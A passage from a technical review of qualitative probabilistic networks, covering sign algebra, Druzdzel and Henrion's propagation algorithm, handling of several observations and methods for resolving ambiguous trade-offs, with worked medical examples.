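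An assumed leak cannot explain why the students treated the two causes as positively related even when they knew nothing about the effect. One possible explanation is the "mutation sampler", a model of human reasoning that the 2025 comparison of four language models also fitted to the students' answers. In this model, a person starts by imagining all the variables present or all absent, then changes them one at a time and judges from the few states visited. Too many of those states have both causes or neither, so the causes seem to go together. The model fitted the students' answers slightly better than an ordinary belief network did. If the model is right, the students' error resembles the one Henrion and Druzdzel warned about, considering a few scenarios and overlooking others that matter.

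In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations help people with such problems. They assigned 124 people in the United Kingdom to see verbal explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or neither. In one of their networks, either a fictitious skin condition or a genetic mutation can cause peeling skin. Participants had to say how strongly the peeling would count as evidence for the condition if they did not know whether the mutation was present.

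The explanations describe each observation's effect given everything else the user knows, because the effect can depend heavily on the order in which observations arrive. For example, the paw marks lower the probability of a cold from 0.52 to 0.27 if Harry sees them before he hears the dog, but only from 0.52 to 0.45 if he sees them afterwards.

All three kinds of explanation improved answers to questions about how one observation changes the effect of another. But the test favored the explanations. Nyberg and colleagues wrote them by hand, and the group without explanations could not enter observations or inspect the probability tables, which ordinary belief-network software allows. For the peeling question, the verbal explanation contained the correct answer, "greatly increases", so participants could find that phrase without working out the inference.

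## Networks with several paths and several observations

Most practical networks have more than one path between some pairs of variables. A program can still multiply the signs along each path, but it then needs a second rule to combine the results.

### Adding signs

The simplest case has an arrow from A to C and a second path A → B → C. To separate the two effects, write P(c | a) and P(c | not-a) as averages over B. Then add and subtract the probability that C would have if A were false but B were as likely as it is when A is true. The difference P(c | a) − P(c | not-a) splits into a direct part,

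P(b | a) × [P(c | a, b) − P(c | not-a, b)] + P(not-b | a) × [P(c | a, not-b) − P(c | not-a, not-b)],

and an indirect part,

[P(b | a) − P(b | not-a)] × [P(c | not-a, b) − P(c | not-a, not-b)].

The direct part is a weighted average of A's effect on C with B held fixed, so it has the sign of the arrow from A to C. The indirect part has the sign product of the arrows A → B and B → C. If neither part is negative, their sum can't be negative either. If one is positive and the other negative, the sign of the sum depends on which is larger. The sign sum, ⊕, records these results:

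| ⊕ | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Adding a zero doesn't change a sum, but adding a question mark makes any sum ambiguous, because an influence of unknown direction might outweigh the others. Renooij and van der Gaag (1999) point out in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* that new question marks come only from adding signs.

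The same split works if A reaches C by two indirect paths, one through B and one through another variable, with the second path taking the place of the direct arrow. Renooij's 1996 thesis proves this case, but the proof is written as though a plus on either path were enough for an overall plus. That can't be right, because the same reasoning would give opposite conclusions when one path is positive and the other negative. The proof works if it uses the signs of both paths together.

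### A trade-off

In the earlier diarrhoea example, antibiotics affect diarrhoea by two paths. The path through typhoid fever has the sign − ⊗ + = −, and the path through the gut's bacteria has the sign + ⊗ + = +, so their combined sign is − ⊕ + = ?. A pair of variables joined by conflicting paths is called a trade-off.

The question mark is correct here because the four signs are compatible with either a positive or a negative overall effect. In Renooij and van der Gaag's invented numbers, antibiotics lower the probability of typhoid by 0.34, which is enough to lower the probability of diarrhoea overall. But if typhoid is rare, antibiotics might lower its probability only from 0.05 to 0.01, while raising the probability of a change in the bacteria from 0.10 to 0.50. With the same table for diarrhoea as before, they would then raise the probability of diarrhoea from 0.06 to 0.09. The overall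 effect reverses even though every arrow keeps its sign, so resolving the trade-off requires some information about the strength of the influences.

### Passing signs through the network

Druzdzel and Henrion's 1993 algorithm finds the effect of one observation on every variable in the network. It starts at the observed variable and passes signs from neighbour to neighbour, using ⊗ to carry a sign across an arrow and ⊕ to combine signs that arrive at the same variable. The version below follows Renooij and van der Gaag's *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2002).

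```
Set the sign of every variable to 0.
Call Propagate(empty trail, observed variable, + if true or − if false).

Propagate(trail, X, message):
    sign[X] ← sign[X] ⊕ message
    add X to trail
    for each active neighbour V of X:
        new ← sign[X] ⊗ sign of the influence between X and V
        if V is not on trail, and sign[V] ⊕ new differs from sign[V]:
            Propagate(trail, V, new)
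```

The neighbours of X are its parents, its children and any other cause linked to it by an earlier observation of a common effect. The product synergy gives the sign of such a link. A neighbour is active if it is unobserved and the connection is open. In particular, a message that reached X from one parent can't continue to another, because the arrows from the two parents converge at X.

We can illustrate the algorithm by adding fever, caused by typhoid, and dehydration, caused by diarrhoea, to the antibiotics network. The network now has six variables and six arrows, and only the arrow from antibiotics to typhoid has a minus sign. Given the observation that a patient has taken antibiotics, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

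| Step | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The observation gives antibiotics a + | antibiotics: 0 ⊕ + = + |
| 2 | Antibiotics to typhoid: + ⊗ − = − | typhoid: 0 ⊕ − = − |
| 3 | Typhoid to diarrhoea: − ⊗ + = − | diarrhoea: 0 ⊕ − = − |
| 4 | Diarrhoea to dehydration: − ⊗ + = − | dehydration: 0 ⊕ − = − |
| 5 | Typhoid to fever: − ⊗ + = − | fever: 0 ⊕ − = − |
| 6 | Antibiotics to bacteria: + ⊗ + = + | bacteria: 0 ⊕ + = + |
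| 7 | Bacteria to diarrhoea: + ⊗ + = + | diarrhoea: − ⊕ + = ? |
| 8 | Diarrhoea to dehydration: ? ⊗ + = ? | dehydration: − ⊕ ? = ? |

After step 3 the program does not pass a sign from diarrhoea to the bacteria, because that would carry the sign from one parent of diarrhoea to the other. After step 6 it returns to diarrhoea by the second path and finds the conflict. It must then revisit dehydration, because the minus from step 4 is out of date.

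The conflicting signs at diarrhoea make dehydration ambiguous but do not affect fever. In larger networks, a question mark often spreads much further. In his master's thesis, *Kwalitatieve modellen voor interactieve milieubeleidsadvisering*, Frank van Kouwen (2003) applied signed networks to environmental policy and observed that adding variables and influences to make a model more detailed often just produces more question marks.

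### Why the algorithm stops

The program visits a variable only if a message would change its sign. According to the table for ⊕, a zero can change to any other sign, a plus or a minus can change only to a question mark, and a question mark never changes. Each variable therefore changes sign at most twice. In the example, diarrhoea and dehydration change twice and the other four variables once, for a total of eight visits.

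On each visit to a variable, the program checks each of its neighbours once, so it checks each arrow or link at most four times, twice from each end. A network of 100 variables has at most 4,950 pairs of neighbours, so the program makes at most 19,800 checks, not counting the work of finding which connections are open. The number of checks grows no faster than the square of the number of variables. The running time of exact numerical methods can grow exponentially, although Renooij and van der Gaag note that these methods are usually manageable for the sparse graphs that people build in practice.

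### Why the program keeps a trail

The versions of the algorithm in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* and *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2000) have no trail. They check only that a message does not go straight back to the variable it has just left, so a message can still travel around a loop if an observed effect has linked two causes.

Suppose winter makes both colds and flu more likely, and each can cause a fever. A patient has a fever, so there is a negative link between cold and flu. The doctor now looks out of the window and sees snow, which is more likely in winter. Without a trail, the program does the following:

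1. It passes a plus from snow to winter.
2. It passes a plus from winter to cold.
3. It passes a minus from cold to flu, across the link.
4. It passes a minus from flu back to winter, whose sign becomes + ⊕ − = ?.

Snow depends only on the season, so it multiplies the odds of winter by the same factor whether or not the patient has a fever. The program's result, that snow might be evidence against winter, is wrong because the program counts a route that passes through winter twice, which is not a path. With a trail, the program stops at flu and the sign for winter stays plus.

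Cold and flu still end with question marks, which is correct. Winter makes flu more likely in general, but it also makes a cold more likely, and a cold would explain the fever without flu.

### Removing variables instead

Wellman's earlier method shrinks the network until only the variables in the question remain. Renooij notes that ⊗ and ⊕ were originally designed for this. To find the effect of antibiotics on diarrhoea, one first deletes fever and dehydration, which are unobserved and have no children. Removing typhoid then replaces the path through it with a single arrow from antibiotics to diarrhoea, with the sign − ⊗ + = −. Removing the bacteria gives a second arrow, with the sign +. The two arrows merge into one, with the sign − ⊕ + = ?.

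The answer agrees with Druzdzel and Henrion's algorithm, but in other cases it can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the doctor wants to know how a fever affects the probability of a change in the patient's gut bacteria. A fever suggests typhoid, which suggests the patient has not taken antibiotics, so a change in the bacteria is less likely. The sign is + ⊗ − ⊗ + = −.

We get this minus if we first delete diarrhoea and dehydration, which are irrelevant to the question. But if we start by reversing the arrow from bacteria to diarrhoea, the final answer is a question mark. As with cold and allergy earlier, the reversal adds an arrow with a question mark between the two causes, typhoid and bacteria. Removing diarrhoea afterwards doesn't help, because ⊕ can never turn a question mark back into a definite sign.

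In numerical networks, the order of inference steps affects only the amount of computation, because each step keeps the probabilities exact. Wellman (1990), in *Graphical inference in qualitative probabilistic networks*, therefore treats minimising ambiguity as a new problem that arises when signs replace numbers.

Passing signs avoids this loss by leaving the graph as it is. It also gives a sign for every variable, whereas a reduced network can be used for only one query because the variables needed for the next have been removed. However, reduction produces another signed network, which shows how the remaining variables influence each other in general, while the signs from Druzdzel and Henrion's program describe the effect of one particular observation.

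### Several observations at once

Doctors often receive several test results at once, and policymakers consider several measures together. Van Kouwen built his network for the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, whose staff wanted to enter policies and targets in any combination. When the entries conflicted, many variables ended with question marks. The variables that kept a definite sign still showed what planners could do to serve both aims, and the institute's experts found the results sensible.

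Druzdzel and Henrion's algorithm accepts only one observation at a time. Druzdzel's 1993 doctoral thesis offered two ways to handle several. A program can enter the observations one after another and add up the resulting signs with ⊕, or it can add a dummy variable as a common child of all the observed variables. In the second method, each arrow into the dummy gets a plus if the observed value is true and a minus if it is false, and the program then enters a single plus for the dummy. *Propagation of Multiple Observations in QPNs Revisited* (Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, 2002) shows that both methods can produce unnecessary question marks, using examples from a network about cancer of the oesophagus.

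In one network, a tumour that is ulcerating or longer than 10 cm is more likely to have grown through the wall of the oesophagus. The two features explain each other away, so the link between them is negative once a doctor knows whether the tumour has grown through the wall. Suppose the doctor learns that the tumour is long and has grown through the wall, and then asks whether it is ulcerating.

| Order | First observation | Second observation | Sum for ulceration |
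|---|---|---|---|
| Length, then growth | 0 | + | + |
| Growth, then length | + | − | ? |

In the first order, length has no effect on ulceration because the doctor doesn't yet know about the growth. In the second, knowing about the growth has already linked the two causes, so the program passes a minus sign across the link. The facts are the same in both cases, but only the first order gives a useful answer.

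The other example is a chain. Long tumours are more likely to be circular and more likely to have grown through the wall, and circularity is related to growth only through length. The doctor learns that a tumour is long but not circular. If the program enters the length first, growth gets a plus, and the second observation changes nothing because the known length blocks the path from circularity. If the program enters "not circular" first, growth gets a minus through length. When it then enters the length, the resulting plus turns that minus into a question mark.

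The dummy method does even worse on the same chain. The program passes a plus from the dummy to length and a minus from the dummy to circularity. It treats only the dummy as observed, so the doctor's observations do not block any paths. The plus travels on from length to circularity, and the minus from circularity to length. All three variables end with question marks, including the two the doctor has measured.

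### An observed effect outweighs a rival cause

The order of the observations should not matter in the ulceration example, since the probability of ulceration given both facts is the same either way. Renooij and colleagues show that the correct sign is always a plus. Suppose A and B are causes of C with no other path between them, A raises the probability of C, and someone learns that both B and C are true. By Bayes' rule, and because A and B are independent to begin with,

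P(a | b, c) = P(c | a, b) × P(a) / P(c | b).

Here P(c | b) is the average of P(c | a, b) and P(c | not-a, b), weighted by P(a) and P(not-a). Subtracting P(a) from both sides and substituting this average gives

P(a | b, c) − P(a) = P(a) × P(not-a) × [P(c | a, b) − P(c | not-a, b)] / P(c | b).

The plus on the arrow from A to C holds in every context, including the one where B is true, so the square bracket can't be negative. The rival cause can therefore cancel some or all of the support that the effect gave to A, but it can't push belief in A below its starting point.

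Harry's sneezing comes close to this limit. The probability that he has an allergy starts at 0.08, rises to 0.52 when he sneezes, and falls to 0.087 when he turns out to have a cold. The net rise of 0.007 matches the formula, which gives 0.08 × 0.92 × (0.99 − 0.90) / 0.907 = 0.007.

The result does not depend on the product synergy, and it also holds if B is false or if the evidence for C is indirect. Druzdzel had already suggested that the direct influence of an observed effect dominates the influence between causes. Renooij and colleagues argue that his proof left out a path that the observation opens, so they proved the result again.

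The program should use a link created by one observation only for later observations. When Harry sneezes, the program passes a plus to cold and a plus to allergy. If it then used the new link between them, it would also pass a minus from cold to allergy and end with a question mark. The question mark would be wrong, because the arrow from allergy to sneezing still has a plus after averaging over whether he has a cold.

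### The repaired method

Renooij and colleagues make two changes to the method of entering observations one at a time. The first follows from the result about rival causes. When several observations arrive together, the program ignores every intercausal link that any of them creates. In the ulceration example, it passes a plus from growth to ulceration and nothing from length, so it reaches the right answer regardless of the order in which the observations are entered.

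The program keeps using links from earlier observations because the answer depends on what the person already knew. If Harry knows he is sneezing and then learns he has a cold, an allergy becomes less likely. But a friend who hears about both the sneezing and the cold in the same phone call should find an allergy slightly more likely than before the call. The program correctly gives a minus for Harry and a plus for the friend.

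The second change deals with blocked paths. For each new observation, the program finds the variables that the other observations, new and old, d-separate from it. Renooij and colleagues call these variables the observation's exclusion set, and the program passes them no sign from that observation. An existing procedure called Bayes-Ball finds the set efficiently. In the chain example, length d-separates circularity from growth, so growth is in circularity's exclusion set and receives only the plus from length.

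The exclusion set must also include the other observed variables, so that no sign passes through them. Suppose a patient has typhoid despite taking antibiotics. If the program enters these two facts one after the other in the basic way, diarrhoea gets a question mark in either order. If antibiotics are entered first, the program finds the original trade-off. If typhoid is entered first, it infers that the patient has probably not taken antibiotics and so is less likely to have disturbed bacteria. With the exclusion sets, the program passes a plus from typhoid to diarrhoea and another from antibiotics through the bacteria to diarrhoea, so diarrhoea gets a plus. The program needs no numbers to settle the conflict, because observing typhoid blocks the path through which antibiotics help.

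Renooij and colleagues also test the method on a network of ten variables with four observations. One of the observed variables separates three others from the rest of the network. With the basic method, a question mark that arises at an intercausal link elsewhere spreads to all three. The repaired method stops it from reaching them. Exclusion sets would also improve the dummy method, but Renooij and colleagues prefer to avoid that method because it changes the graph.

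### Are these the strongest possible signs?

Renooij and colleagues claim that their method returns the strongest signs that can be derived from the network. They reason that no variable ever receives a sign it should not, so no unnecessary question mark can arise. But the underlying algorithm does not always give the strongest sign for a single observation, so this conclusion does not follow.

A patient has a cough. Bronchitis causes coughing, and damp housing makes bronchitis more likely. The patient may also be using an inhaler that prevents bronchitis but irritates the throat, so it has a negative influence on bronchitis and a positive influence on coughing. The cough is evidence of damp housing because the only path between them runs through bronchitis and has the sign + ⊗ + = +. The inhaler can't change this sign because it is unrelated to the housing.

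The program can still get a question mark. If it goes to the inhaler first, it passes a plus from cough to inhaler and then a minus from inhaler to bronchitis. When it then passes a plus directly from cough to bronchitis, the sign of bronchitis becomes − ⊕ + = ?, and the program passes this combined sign on to damp housing. It should pass on only the plus, because the minus came from one parent of bronchitis and should have no effect on another parent.

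If smoking, which makes both bronchitis and coughing more likely, replaces the inhaler in the example, the program gives a wrong answer instead of a weak one. It passes a plus from cough to smoking and from smoking to bronchitis. The plus has to stop there, because damp housing is another parent of bronchitis. Since bronchitis already has a plus, the direct message from cough would not change it, and the program does not visit bronchitis again. Damp housing therefore keeps the zero it started with, as if a cough had no bearing on it. If the program had gone to bronchitis before smoking, it would have found the correct sign for damp housing, a plus.

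Renooij and colleagues word the rule for active neighbours differently, so that the program passes a sign to every neighbour that is not d-separated from the observed variable, whichever way the message arrived. This fixes the smoking example, because damp housing is not d-separated from the cough, but it does not fix the inhaler example. It also creates a new problem in the antibiotics network, where the program could now pass a minus from diarrhoea to the bacteria. The bacteria would then get a question mark even though the arrow from antibiotics already settles their sign.

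Keeping two signs for each variable would solve all three examples. One sign would combine the messages from the variable's parents, which may continue only to its children. The other would combine all other messages, which may continue to both parents and children. Each sign could change at most twice, so the program would make at most about twice as many visits. Van Kouwen, Renooij and Schot published their own revision of the algorithm in 2009, after finding that the original could give incorrect signs as well as unnecessarily weak ones.

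## Ambiguous results and how to resolve them

### How one question mark spreads

An algorithm that always found the strongest possible sign would still return many question marks, and a single one can make most of a network's answers ambiguous. Liu and Wellman (1998) give the example of a flu shot in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*. The shot makes flu less likely and pain more likely, and both flu and pain reduce a person's well-being. The path through flu has the sign − ⊗ − = + and the path through pain has the sign + ⊗ − = −, so well-being gets a question mark.

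Suppose we add that people who feel well are more likely to go to work and less likely to see a doctor, and that going to work makes them more likely to meet a deadline. Work, doctor and deadline all get question marks too, and adding another path with a definite sign wouldn't remove them. Only flu and pain, which come before the conflict, keep their signs.

Every arrow in this example has a definite sign, and the result is ambiguous because two paths have opposite signs. Resolving the ambiguity requires knowing which path is stronger. In the earlier example of cancer in the neck nodes, the arrow itself has a question mark because the sign of the influence depends on the tumour's location, so the location is what one needs to know.

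### Strong and weak influences

To resolve conflicting paths, Renooij and van der Gaag proposed in 1999 that experts sort influences into strong and weak ones. *Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs* (2006) develops the rules more fully. In every context, a strong influence changes the probability of the effect by at least a cut-off α between 0 and 1, and a weak one changes it by at most α. Experts don't have to name a value for α, as long as every influence they call strong is at least as large as every influence they call weak.

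With α = 0.30, the arrows in the antibiotics network have these signs, where a double sign means strong:

| Arrow | Size of the effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics → typhoid | 0.34 | −− |
| Typhoid → diarrhoea | 0.79 or 0.80 | ++ |
| Antibiotics → bacteria | 0.05 | + |
| Bacteria → diarrhoea | 0.14 or 0.15 | + |

Some arrows fit neither class. An allergy raises the probability that Harry sneezes by 0.90 if he has no cold but by only 0.09 if he has one, so no cut-off between those two numbers can classify the arrow from allergy to sneezing. The network's builder would have to record it as a plus of unknown strength.

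Effects multiply along a chain, so two strong links in sequence have a combined effect of at least α², or 0.09 when α = 0.30. The chain may therefore be weaker than a single weak link, which can have any strength up to 0.30. But it is at least as strong as a chain of two weak links, whose effect is at most α².

To make such comparisons, the program attaches an exponent to each sign. A sign of ++² means a positive effect of at least α², and +² means a positive effect of at most α². Every arrow starts with exponent 1, and signs combine along a chain as follows:

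- Two strong links give a strong sign, and their exponents add.
- Two weak links give a weak sign, and their exponents add.
- A strong link and a weak link give a weak sign with the weak link's exponent, because the strong link's effect could be as large as 1.

If a strong path with exponent i conflicts with a weak path with exponent j, the result takes the sign of the strong path when i ≤ j, because αⁱ is then at least as large as αʲ. In all other conflicts the result is a question mark.

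These rules resolve the antibiotics trade-off. The path through typhoid has the sign −−², so it lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.09. The path through the bacteria has the sign +², so it raises the probability by at most 0.09. The overall influence is therefore negative, but its strength is unknown.

The rules cannot resolve the earlier variant in which typhoid is rare. In that variant, antibiotics lower the probability of typhoid by 0.04 and raise the probability of a change in the bacteria by 0.40. With the same α, each path contains one strong and one weak link, so the paths have signs −¹ and +¹. Each effect can be any size up to 0.30, so the combined sign is a question mark, although a calculation with the actual probabilities shows that diarrhoea becomes more likely.

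Choosing another cut-off doesn't help. If α is 0.04 or less, all four arrows are strong. If it is between 0.04 and 0.14, the effect through the bacteria is only certain to be at least α², while the effect through typhoid could be as large as α. If it is 0.15 or more, both paths are weak.

### Adding several paths

Two weak paths with the same sign can add up to more than α, so their sum may not be weak. The simpler version of the method records the sum's strength as unknown. The richer version keeps a list of all the exponents of α, so it can determine, for example, that a negative effect of at least α + α² outweighs a positive effect of at most α + α³. It can't determine whether one strong arrow outweighs two weak ones, because the combined effect of the weak ones could be as large as 2α.

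The result can also depend on the order in which signs are added. Suppose a strong plus, a weak plus and a weak minus all have the same exponent. If the program adds the two pluses first, the total is a strong plus, which outweighs the minus. If it adds the two weak signs first, the total is a question mark, and adding the strong plus doesn't change that. Renooij and van der Gaag suggest adding all the positive signs and all the negative signs separately before comparing them.

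Reversing an arrow preserves the sign of an influence but not its strength, as the earlier example of a test for a rare disease showed. Experts therefore have to judge the strength of each arrow in both directions, or the program has to treat the reversed strength as unknown.

### Certainties and orders of magnitude

An influence can also be so strong that no other influence matters. Parsons (1995), in *Refining reasoning in qualitative probabilistic networks*, called an influence categorical if the cause makes its effect certain, or impossible, whatever the values of the other parents. In his example, illness makes a stay in hospital more likely, while exercise makes one less likely by keeping a person fit. For someone who exercises but falls ill, ordinary signs give a question mark. But if illness always leads to hospital, as Parsons's mother believes in the example, exercise makes no difference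 once the person is ill.

Two categorical influences can't conflict, because the same effect would have to be both certain and impossible. But a categorical influence resolves a conflict only if its cause is certain. If a symptom merely makes illness more likely, the influences of illness and exercise conflict again. Renooij and van der Gaag also expect few, if any, such deterministic relationships in real applications.

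Parsons's second proposal was to compare the sizes of influences in pairs. The network builder can describe one influence as negligible beside another, distant from it, comparable to it or close to it. If the effect of fitness on hospital stays is negligible beside that of illness, and the evidence changes the probabilities of fitness and illness by similar amounts, a hospital stay becomes more likely. If the two effects are only comparable, the question mark remains. Renooij and van der Gaag object that the builder has to relate every pair of influences, and a network with 46 arrows has 1,035 pairs.

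Parsons's third proposal was to sort influences and changes in probability into ranges with names such as "big", "medium" and "little". In one example, with the boundaries he suggests as typical, illness raises the probability of a hospital stay by between 0.33 and 1, and fitness lowers it by between 0 and 0.67. He concludes that a stay becomes more likely, because both ends of the first range are higher. But Renooij and van der Gaag point out that such ranges can overlap. A rise of 0.40 and a fall of 0.60 would fit these ranges and make a stay less likely.

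### Kappa strengths

With only two levels of strength, many trade-offs remain unresolved. In *Using Kappas as Indicators of Strength in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Renooij, Parsons and Pardieck allow any number of levels by borrowing from the kappa calculus, which ranks beliefs with whole numbers. The network's builder chooses a base ε between 0 and 1, and an influence has kappa value n if its size is greater than εⁿ⁺¹ and at most εⁿ. Higher values therefore mean weaker influences. Because an influence can vary in size between contexts, each arrow has a range of kappa values.

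This finer scale can resolve the example with rare typhoid. With ε = 0.8, the two arrows on the path through typhoid have kappa values of 14 and 1. Adding the values along a path gives its largest possible effect, so this path lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at most 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035. The arrows on the path through the bacteria have values of 4 and 8. Their sizes are greater than 0.8⁵ and 0.8⁹, so together they raise the probability by more than 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044. This is more than the largest possible decrease through typhoid, so the overall sign is a plus.

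But the rule for adding paths is unreliable when the base ε is as large as 0.8. When two influences have the same sign, the program records only the larger one, which is a good approximation if ε is very small. Suppose a second negative path could also lower the probability by up to 0.035. The program would still record a maximum fall of 0.035 and return a plus, although the two paths together could lower the probability by 0.07 and outweigh a rise of 0.044.

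Renooij and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can affect the sign as well as the strength. A very small base would avoid them but would also remove most distinctions. With ε = 0.001, every arrow in the antibiotics example has a kappa value of 0. They accept that real applications need a larger base, because differences in probability are rarely all close to 0 or 1.

### Isolating the conflict

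Even if nobody can supply the strengths of the influences in advance, a program can report which comparison would resolve the ambiguity. In *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*, Renooij and colleagues describe a method that starts with the observation and the variable of interest and discards everything that is not on an open path between them. If we want to know how the flu shot affects the chance of meeting a deadline, the method discards the visit to the doctor.

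The program then looks for the pivot, which is the ambiguous variable nearest the observation whose sign, if it were definite, would also give the variable of interest a definite sign. In the flu example, the pivot is well-being. Work and the deadline are also ambiguous, but only because they depend on well-being. Instead of a question mark at the deadline, the program can therefore report that the shot makes meeting the deadline more likely if its protection against flu outweighs the pain.

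The search for the pivot is fast because every open path from the observation to the variable of interest must pass through it. Unless the pivot is the variable of interest itself, removing it would split the remaining network in two. A standard graph algorithm finds all the variables with this property. The program tests them one at a time, working back from the variable of interest, by sending a plus from each to see whether the result is definite.

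In larger networks the condition may depend on other ambiguous variables. In Renooij and colleagues' example, two such variables affect the pivot C: I has a positive influence and G a negative one. If I rises and G falls, both changes raise C, and the program doesn't need to compare the strengths of the influences. If both rise, C gets the sign of the stronger influence. The program can then examine I and G in the same way, and continue until it reaches the observation.

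An expert can see from the output which judgement is missing, so a network builder can ask about two influences instead of grading every arrow. However, the method assumes that no arrow has a question mark of its own. Renooij and colleagues illustrate it with this one example and report no tests on real networks.

### Using numbers only where needed

Liu and Wellman assume that all the probabilities are available but try to use as few as possible. Their program removes variables that are irrelevant to the question, then passes signs through the rest. If the answer is a question mark, the program finds where the ambiguity arose and removes a variable there by exact calculation, averaging over its values. It then works out the signs of the new arrows from the new probabilities and passes signs through the network again. To find how the flu shot affects the deadline, for example, it might remove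 pain and then flu. This leaves a single arrow from the shot to well-being, whose sign the program works out from the probabilities. If that sign is definite, the program can find the rest of the answer by combining signs, without removing well-being or work.

One test of the method used 10,000 random networks of ten variables for each of four settings. The last column of the table shows how many variables the program had to remove, as a percentage of the number a full calculation would remove.

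| Variables after pruning (average) | Arrows after pruning (average) | Most values per variable | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 14.2 | 2 | 69.7% |
| 8.0 | 14.4 | 3 | 73.0% |
| 9.2 | 26.1 | 2 | 84.6% |
| 9.4 | 26.8 | 3 | 85.5% |

The saving was about 30 percent at best and about 15 percent in the denser networks. These are modest gains on very small networks, measured in operations rather than running time. Liu and Wellman also left out networks in which the exact answer was itself ambiguous, where the program would have had to do the whole calculation.

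Their second method, which they describe but do not test, calculates bounds instead of exact probabilities. It merges some of a variable's values to get a smaller network, then separates them step by step until the bounds are tight enough to determine the sign.

Both methods give up one of the main attractions of signs, since somebody has to fill in all the tables first. Liu and Wellman acknowledge this, and suggest that this is perhaps the main reason qualitative methods have had little practical use. They argue that signs are useful in a numerical network because they make computation faster and explanations clearer.

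### Signs for each context

When an influence changes direction, the builder can give the arrow a separate sign for each context, which Renooij and colleagues call context-specific signs. The arrow to the neck nodes would have a plus for lower tumours, a minus for upper ones and a question mark if the location is unknown. Before the program passes a sign along an arrow, it checks which of the other parents have been observed and uses the sign for that context.

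The same device can settle some conflicts between paths. In the earlier example of surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, the operation may remove the tumour, which makes the patient more likely to survive for a year, but may also cause a lung complication, which makes survival less likely. Ordinary signs give a question mark for every patient. But only smokers suffer the complication, so the arrow from surgery to the complication can have a zero for non-smokers. For them, the overall sign of surgery's influence on survival is (+ ⊗ +) ⊕ (0 ⊗ −) = +.

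This matches the probabilities, since surgery raises a non-smoker's chance of surviving the year from 0.50 to 0.70. In the same tables, surgery lowers a smoker's chance from 0.50 to 0.24. The signs can't show this drop, because both paths remain active and the program still returns a question mark.

If the variable an arrow points to has ten other true-or-false parents, the arrow has 1,024 full contexts, but the builder doesn't have to specify a sign for each. Suppose an influence is positive (≥ 0) whenever E is false and negative (≤ 0) whenever D is false. When both are false, the influence must satisfy both inequalities, so it is zero. A program can derive the signs of larger contexts from those of smaller ones in this way.

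Renooij and colleagues worked out the signs of two real numerical networks to see how much information ordinary signs hide. ALARM, a network for monitoring patients, has 37 variables, and OESOCA, which concerns cancer of the oesophagus, has 42. For each arrow they checked every context, meaning every combination of values of the effect's other parents.

| | ALARM | OESOCA |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 46 | 59 |
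| Arrows with a question mark | 20 | 15 |
| Contexts of those arrows | 108 | 49 |
| Contexts in which they have a definite sign | 70 | 11 |
| Contexts in which they remain ambiguous | 38 | 38 |
| Contexts of arrows with a plus or minus | 110 | 126 |
| Contexts in which their influence is zero | 32 | 16 |

(For ALARM, the original table prints 28 ambiguous contexts, but its totals and the accompanying text require 38.)

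Context accounts for most of the ambiguity in the ALARM network but less than a quarter of it in OESOCA. Any influence that is still ambiguous within a fixed context must involve a variable with more than two values, because the sign of an influence between two binary variables depends on a single difference between probabilities, which is always positive, negative or zero. With more values, the probability of a high value for the child may rise and then fall as the parent's value increases.

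The counts also depend on how each variable's values are ranked. Renooij and colleagues used the order in which each network lists them, although some variables in OESOCA, such as the shape of the tumour, have no natural order. The program can use the sign for a full context only if someone has observed all the other parents, which is often impossible in practice.

### Signs for the current situation

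Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2003) point out in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* that when the context is unobserved, an influence that varies with context still has a definite average effect, given the current probability of each context. They call the sign of this average a situational sign.

In their example, a training session makes fit people feel better and unfit people feel worse. The probability that a person is fit is 0.4. On average, training lowers the probability of feeling well from 0.51 to 0.39, so the situational sign is a minus. Their figures imply that training raises the probability by 0.15 for a fit person and lowers it by 0.30 for an unfit one, which makes the average effect

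−0.30 + 0.45 × P(fit).

This is negative until the probability of being fit reaches about 0.67.

Wellman had rejected signs based on averages because they can be wrong in particular cases. Bolt and colleagues address this by updating the sign when evidence arrives. The 0.45 in the formula is the additive difference for training and fitness. Its sign, the additive synergy, is positive, so the average effect rises and falls with the probability of fitness. If the person gets out of breath on the stairs, fitness becomes less likely, the average effect falls further below zero and the minus is still correct. If the person climbs them easily, fitness becomes more likely and the average effect rises. It may now be above zero, so the program replaces the minus with a question mark.

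The program can recover a definite sign if someone later finds out whether the person is fit. Because the influence of training changes direction with fitness and the synergy is positive, training must help fit people and harm unfit ones. The new sign is positive for a fit person and negative for an unfit one, whatever the situational sign was before.

A situational sign may turn out to be out of date after the program has used it. The program then corrects the sign and starts again. Each situational sign can change only once per observation, so the number of restarts cannot exceed the number of situational signs, and the method remains fast.

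An expert has to supply the first set of situational signs, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. To say that training makes people feel worse on average, the expert needs some idea of how many of them are unfit. The signs would also need checking before anyone applied the network to a different group, such as athletes. Bolt and colleagues give no counts for real networks, so it is unclear how long situational signs usually last before evidence turns them into question marks.

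### The computational price

Ordinary signs are fast to compute because each variable's sign can change at most twice. This limit doesn't hold for strong and weak signs, because the list of exponents at a variable may change whenever a message arrives by another path. The number of paths can grow very quickly. If a path splits in two and rejoins ten times in a row, a network of only 31 variables has 1,024 paths from one end to the other.

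Renooij and van der Gaag suggest two ways to limit the work. The program can return to ordinary signs at any variable that has received too many messages, which may weaken the answer but can't make it wrong. Or the builder can grade strengths only in the parts of the network where paths conflict. This also makes the experts' task easier, because they compare only a few influences at a time and can use a different cut-off in each part.

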